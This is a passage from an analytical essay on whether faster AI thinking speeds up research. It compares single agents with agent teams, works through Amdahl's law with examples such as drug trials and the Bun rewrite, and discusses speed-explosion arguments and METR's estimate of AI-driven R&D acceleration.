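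Liu and colleagues propose that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making a series of dependent decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial in general. Their theory rests on a widely held but unproved assumption that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time can't be split efficiently. It also concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases may split well or have approximate solutions that can be computed in parallel. For problems that need exponentially many steps, such as trying every combination of a lock, the amount of work matters more than its order, so a group is at less of a disadvantage against a fast mind.

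The theory also applies to language models. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much serial work it can do in a single pass. It can do more by writing out its reasoning, because each new token can build on the earlier ones. A million copies writing one token each therefore can't replace one copy writing a million tokens on an inherently serial problem.

### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came close to testing a group against a fast mind. They gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams, and allowed a single agent as many total steps as a whole team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. The other three used a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. The table compares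 the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team with those of single agents.

| Test | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer tasks done with typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the video game *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

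On financial analysis, the average score rose from 35 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for teams with a coordinator. On *Minecraft* planning, it fell from 57 per cent for single agents to 35 per cent for the best kind of team and 17 per cent for the worst. The smaller differences in the software and typed-command tests are weak evidence, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

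The *Minecraft* records show how teams wasted steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Messages between the agents also used up part of a budget that the single agent could use for the task.

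In the financial result, teams did better than one agent with the same limit, which poses a difficulty for *Superintelligence 5*. The single agent could have imitated a team by investigating each side of a company in turn, but it followed one search after another and covered too little. The argument for fast minds shows what they could do if they organised their time well. An agent that doesn't think to divide its time this way may do better as part of a team that divides the work.

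But the teams may also have done more work. Kim and colleagues put coordination overhead at 58 to 515 per cent relative to a single agent, and a single agent may stop before using all its allowed steps. They also found that extra agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested, the best of which were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models might coordinate better, but they would also exceed the 45 per cent threshold on more tasks.

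Adding agents has also run into limits in building web applications. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens each agent used as the team grew. If the work divided perfectly, that number would keep falling. It fell only until the team had about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of their effort. Total token use also kept growing. These figures don't measure speed or quality, so a larger team might still have finished sooner or produced a better application.

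### A search that split well

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a discovery by a much larger team of Claude agents. The agents searched genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found one beside a row of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used method of gene editing. The new system's function is still unknown. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a University of Copenhagen researcher says the finding matches work his team had shared with Claude.

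About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, according to a Chinese newspaper report (张, 2026, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*). That is about 2.3 agent-years if every agent ran the whole time. They used about 210 million tokens, which would be fewer than three tokens a second per agent, so either many of them finished early or they spent most of the time waiting for other programs. A single agent writing 62 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.1, could write 210 million tokens in 39 days. Working in parallel therefore saved a lot of time, but perhaps much less than 2.3 years.

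In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search that suited a team because the agents could examine different enzymes independently. The agents started with nearly 200,000 enzymes, narrowed them down to about 3,500 candidate systems and then concentrated on 20. The researchers explain that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance and miss anything odd that falls outside them. Human experts can spot such oddities, but there is too much data for them to read. The agents didn't need different ways of thinking to be useful, since each could look at different data.

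One agent made the discovery through a short chain of reasoning. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, it noticed the evenly spaced repeats. It then compared them with known families, counted them, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review. Extra agents could hardly have sped up those steps. If the steps took an hour, the search would have taken at least that long with any number of agents, but agents that ran twice as fast might have needed only half the time.

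### More copies or more speed

Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of a system doesn't make any individual model more intelligent, though an organisation made up of them may be much more intelligent. If a thousand copies each answer a different customer, the answers are no better than before. But copies that divide up one hard problem and check each other's work may produce an answer that none of them would have reached alone. On the Legg–Hutter measure, such an organisation can count as an agent with its own policy, and so get its own score.

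Similarly, a pure speed-up, like the thousand copies with a thousand customers, produces more answers in an hour but no better ones. A fast mind that thinks for longer is more like the organisation, with hours of thought in place of members. The thinking done in each hour is no better than before, but a thousand hours together may solve a problem that one hour could not.

With people, it is easier to credit a result to one fast mind than to any one member of a group. A company can design an airliner that no employee fully understands, so no single employee has the company's ability to design airliners. A person who spends a thousand hours on a problem learns as she goes and may well be able to explain the whole solution at the end. This difference is less clear for today's language models, because what a model has worked out on a task is mostly in its written record, and another copy could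 continue from that record. A thousand copies working in relay would then do what one copy would have done by working a thousand times as long.

Genewein and colleagues expect groups of AI systems to have some advantages over groups of people. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. This would reduce communication overhead, but it would not shorten tasks whose steps have to be done one after another.

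They also imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to argue that such a group would fall short of superintelligence. The gain from running each system faster would multiply the gain from having many of them. For example, if nine-tenths of a job can be split up, a million copies finish it about ten times as fast as one copy would. Making every copy a hundred times faster raises that to about a thousand times.

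## What can a fast mind achieve in a world that does not speed up?

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait for everything that happens outside it. If it plants a seed to test whether the seed will germinate, it has to wait as many days as a gardener would. The value of its speed depends on how much of a job consists of waiting, and on whether extra thought can make some of that waiting unnecessary.

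### What stays slow

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists the steps a new drug must go through. Chemists need days or weeks to make the compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, clinical trials take years, and checking for long-term effects can take decades. Much of that time passes inside living bodies, and a researcher's faster thinking doesn't make them respond to a drug any sooner. Building is slow for similar reasons, since concrete has to set and ships have to cross oceans.

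Other people would not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mention that the US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

Even two fast minds talking to each other would face long waits if they were far apart, because no signal can travel faster than light. The table shows how long some ordinary delays would feel to a mind running a million times faster than a human mind.

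| Delay | Wall-clock time | Time as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| Light travelling from London to New York and back | 37 milliseconds | 10 hours |
| Loading a web page | 1 second | 11.6 days |
| Running a short software test | 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| Notice of a regulator's meeting | 15 days | 41,000 years |
| A short clinical trial | 1 year | A million years |

### A project with 100 hours of waiting

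Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of thought and 100 hours of waiting for experiments, and that the two can't overlap. A person working around the clock would finish in 1,100 hours. A mind running a million times faster would do the thinking in 3.6 seconds but still have to wait 100 hours, so it would finish the project only about 11 times as fast.

In general, if the thinking takes *H* hours at human speed, the waiting takes *W* hours, and the mind runs *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

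(*H* + *W*) / (*H*/*k* + *W*).

This is Amdahl's law, with waiting in place of the work that must be done in sequence. However large *k* becomes, the project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1 + *H*/*W*, which is 11 here.

| Speed of thought | Time to finish | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 200 hours | 5.5× |
| 100× | 110 hours | 10× |
| 1,000× | 101 hours | 10.9× |
| 1,000,000× | 100 hours | 11× |

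Most of the benefit comes from the first hundredfold increase in speed, and a further 10,000-fold increase saves less than ten hours. If the same project needed only six minutes of waiting, the limit on the overall speedup would be about 10,000 instead of 11. A fast mind would therefore do much better at pure mathematics than at pharmacology, which involves more waiting.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* illustrates these limits with a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for it. Google could send its Android programmers in and get a year's worth of improvements the next day, but it would still have to test them in real conditions, review them and deliver them to customers. A researcher whose laptop broke, or who needed one answer by email, might be stuck inside for months.

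An emulated brain would be much better off, because it would be in contact with the outside world and could work on something else while it waited. During the 100 hours of experiments in the example project, a mind running a million times faster than a human's could do the thinking for 100,000 such projects. Each would still take at least 100 hours, and together they would need 100,000 sets of laboratory equipment. Speed therefore increases the number of projects a mind can run more than it shortens any one of them.

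### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Software development involves much shorter waits than drug development, since a programmer can often find out within minutes whether a change works. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the job took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

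Bun already had an automated test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. Sumner wanted the new version to behave like the old one, so passing the tests was nearly the same as succeeding. Someone inventing a new product would have no such test suite and might need to watch customers use the product.

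Checking still took most of the time. In the first nine hours of recorded changes, the agents added more than 750,000 lines, but Sumner says none of the code worked yet. The agents spent most of the remaining ten days getting the program to compile, start and pass its tests. Sumner had forbidden them to run slow commands, including the Rust compile command, while they wrote the first version. Some of the tests took more than a minute, which would feel like two years to a mind running a million times faster than a human's.

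The port is also better evidence for the power of many minds than of one fast mind. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, dividing the 1,448 files among them. Together they wrote 690 million tokens. A single copy would have needed about 128 days for the writing alone at 62 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model Sumner used.

Releasing the new version took longer than writing it. Sumner merged the code in mid-May, but in July the public could still get it only as a preview, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported. It was already running inside Anthropic's coding tool, apparently on millions of devices. By July the Bun team had fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced and completed 11 rounds of security review.

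### Needing fewer experiments

A fast mind spends less time thinking during a project, but a better mind may also shorten the waiting by running fewer experiments. Suppose the 100 hours of waiting in the earlier example consist of 20 experiments that take five hours each. An ordinary researcher might need all 20, but a better one might see that four are enough. If both ran a million times faster than a person, the ordinary researcher would finish in 100 hours and the better one in 20.

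Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation of this difference. An agent faces hypotheses, some of which would improve its position if it tested and confirmed them. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence determines only how well the agent chooses what to test next. A "superintelligent" agent picks the most productive hypothesis available 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random, while a "regular" agent picks the most productive one only 10 per cent of the time.

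In the easiest version, the agents already know 70 of the 100 useful facts, and no worthless hypotheses have been added. The superintelligent agent finishes in 12 steps, 1.8 times as fast as the regular agent, which takes about 22. In a noisier version, three-quarters of the hypotheses are worthless. The superintelligent agent then takes 13 steps, but the regular agent takes about 98 because it keeps testing worthless hypotheses, so the superintelligent agent's advantage grows to 7.5 times.

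A short formula explains the pattern. If *β* is the share of the time that the agent picks the best hypothesis, and *r* is the share of hypotheses that are productive, its chance of a productive test is

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*.

When half the hypotheses are productive, this gives the superintelligent agent a 95 per cent chance and the regular one a 55 per cent chance, so the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred is productive, the chances are 90 and 11 per cent, and the better agent is 8.3 times as fast. The speed ratio can never exceed nine, which is the ratio of the two values of *β*.

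An agent that chooses well still has to wait for each test to finish. Luuk compared a digital setting with a physical one in which each test took 100 times as long. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Luuk also added steps that required slow approval from an institution. These steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital setting, since both had to wait for the same approvals.

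Thinking takes no time in this simulation, so making any of the agents think a million times faster would not change the results. This assumption suits drug discovery better than mathematics. Luuk presents the model as an illustration rather than a forecast. The model also leaves out agents that combine earlier discoveries in new ways or learn by reasoning alone.

### Could longer thought replace the experiments?

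Luuk compares minds that do the same amount of thinking, but a fast mind can do more thinking between experiments. If each experiment takes a week, a mind sped up a million times can do about 19,000 years' worth of thinking before the next one, and it may choose that experiment better as a result.

Suppose an engineer is looking for a break in a cable made of 1,024 segments. Each test takes an hour and shows whether a signal reaches a particular point. Checking the segments in order takes about 512 tests on average. Testing the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the break, and so on, takes ten. An ordinary engineer who had never heard of this method could probably work it out in an afternoon. The same engineer running a million times faster would do so in about 14 milliseconds, and would then need the same ten hours of testing as a better engineer who saw the method immediately.

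If the break is equally likely to be in any segment, no method can average fewer than ten tests, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. The most brilliant mind would have to wait ten hours as well. It could do better only if it had other evidence, such as a record of where earlier breaks had occurred. An ordinary mind with enough time might also find the clue in that record, or might never notice that the record was relevant.

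Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. The example only partly supports him, because the prediction was right, and anyone who trusted it could have built on it decades earlier. But physicists also make wrong predictions, and they often need an experiment to tell which ones are wrong.

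Luuk gives a better example in Archimedes, who was presumably as able as the great scientists of later centuries. Luuk says he couldn't have arrived at relativity because he lacked the measurements that led to it. With thousands of years to think, Archimedes might have developed much more of mathematics, including calculus, since mathematics needs no instruments. But he would still have had no reason to suspect that light travels at the same speed for every observer.

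A fast ordinary mind can match a better one wherever the evidence already contains the answer and ordinary reasoning would eventually find it. It falls behind if it can't recognise the promising hypothesis even after 19,000 years of thought. Nobody knows how often that would happen, because nobody has measured what such long thought can do. In the noisy version of the simulation, at a week per test, the regular agent would need about 98 weeks and the superintelligent one 13, so better choices could save the regular agent at most about 85 weeks.

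### Building the other kinds

If the fast mind can't find the right hypothesis itself, it could try to build a mind that can. Bostrom says speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach, meaning what they can do themselves, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

AI companies already offer a modest example of indirect reach. The engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built models that found the new algorithms for 3-SAT, which may or may not have been within the engineers' direct reach.

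However, indirect reach is a poor test of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that humanity might already count as superintelligent by this test, because people could hypothetically invent a superintelligence and have it perform any task at a superintelligent level. They consider this contrary to the spirit of the term, and their definition rules it out.

Bostrom's claim also doesn't specify how long a fast mind would take to build a better one. The work might require new chips, new factories and long experiments to see which designs worked. If five years of it couldn't be hurried, the fast mind would need at least five years, whatever its speed. It would also have to be capable of finding the design, which a dog's mind wouldn't be at any speed. Bostrom's claim rests on the assumption that a fast human mind would be capable enough, which seems plausible given how far people have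 come at ordinary speed.

### The speed explosion

A fast mind could also use its speed to design faster computers, and then run on them. Chalmers calls the result a speed explosion and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers also quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996.

Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once AIs as capable as people do the designing, what matters is two years as they experience them. The first doubling takes two years by the clock. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

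2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into those four years. After about 20 doublings, with two minutes of the fourth year left, the AIs would be running at a million times their original speed. The next doubling would take one minute, in which they would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and start running on it.

In the series, every part of the work speeds up along with the designers. Suppose instead that building and installing the chips takes three months of each doubling and never gets faster. The other 21 months are spent thinking, which speeds up as before.

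| Speed reached | Time if everything speeds up | Time if three months per doubling never speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 32× | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| About 1,000× | Just under 4 years | 6 years |
| About a million× | Just under 4 years | 8.5 years |
| About a trillion× | Just under 4 years | 13.5 years |

Speed would still grow very fast, but it would settle into doubling every three months and never become infinite. If the AIs also automated the factories, the doubling time might shrink, though chemical processes and deliveries would still take some time.

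Chalmers says that physics would eventually stop the doublings, whether through relativity and quantum mechanics or just a finite supply of energy. He adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the limit, so speed could still rise far beyond the human level. Hutter agrees and describes two ways for computing power to grow. Engineers could make better computers from the same matter until they reached the best possible design, or they could turn more matter into computers, spreading outwards no faster than light. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in real systems to level off long before it becomes infinite, but say nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

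According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked his article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was a bigger obstacle to AI than hardware.

Chalmers also points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. Designers could make the same mind faster and faster without improving its ideas, or make each generation more intelligent but no faster. If every generation took two years and was 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would double in about 15 years, if it can be measured on such a scale. With both kinds of progress, each generation would be more intelligent and arrive sooner, so the series would again finish within four years.

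### Is AI already speeding up research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as particle physics and drug development. They also expect human decisions to lag behind, and compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

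Their forecast relies mainly on how much thinking AI systems will do. They estimate that this is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking. That growth could come from running more copies of better models, even if no copy thought faster than today's models do.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider speed more directly in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power for experiments.

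| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | No better than today's median researcher |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years, lived through in one year | 200,000 | All as good as the best human researchers |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, but that automation would barely help, has to explain why extra speed stops mattering at just the level today's companies have reached.

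One possible explanation is that people need more than a week just to get started, which would hurt SlowCorp more than a long year would help anyone else. Companies may also have adjusted their staff to the computing power they have. A farm with too little water loses most of its wheat, but extra water adds little if the amount of land stays the same. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this adjustment matters much, because AI researchers kept making progress while their computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years.

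Even their best guess is well below the 50-fold increase in working time, although AutomatedCorp also has more and better staff. Waiting could easily account for a gap of that size. If 3 per cent of the work took as long as before, a 50-fold speed-up in the rest would make the whole only about 20 times faster. But the comparison changes the speed, number and quality of staff at once, so we can't tell from it how much speed alone would contribute.

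The best evidence from a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Results on a combined index of benchmarks have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from other developers.

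METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

More code doesn't translate directly into more research either, because research also requires computing power and work other than coding. Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a note about an eightfold rise in the code produced at Anthropic, which need not mean an eightfold rise in discoveries. A commenter on the note described a similar experience with new products, where their team can now test more ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Luuk's simulation would predict roughly this for a team that tests faster without choosing ideas any better.

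Faster research is not by itself evidence of faster thinking. Anthropic could double its rate of progress by running more copies of Claude, giving them better ideas to work from, or buying more chips for experiments. The leading models still generate text at roughly the same speed as several years ago, so faster thinking can explain little of the acceleration in research. Faster thinking could also barely speed up research if the researchers already spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.
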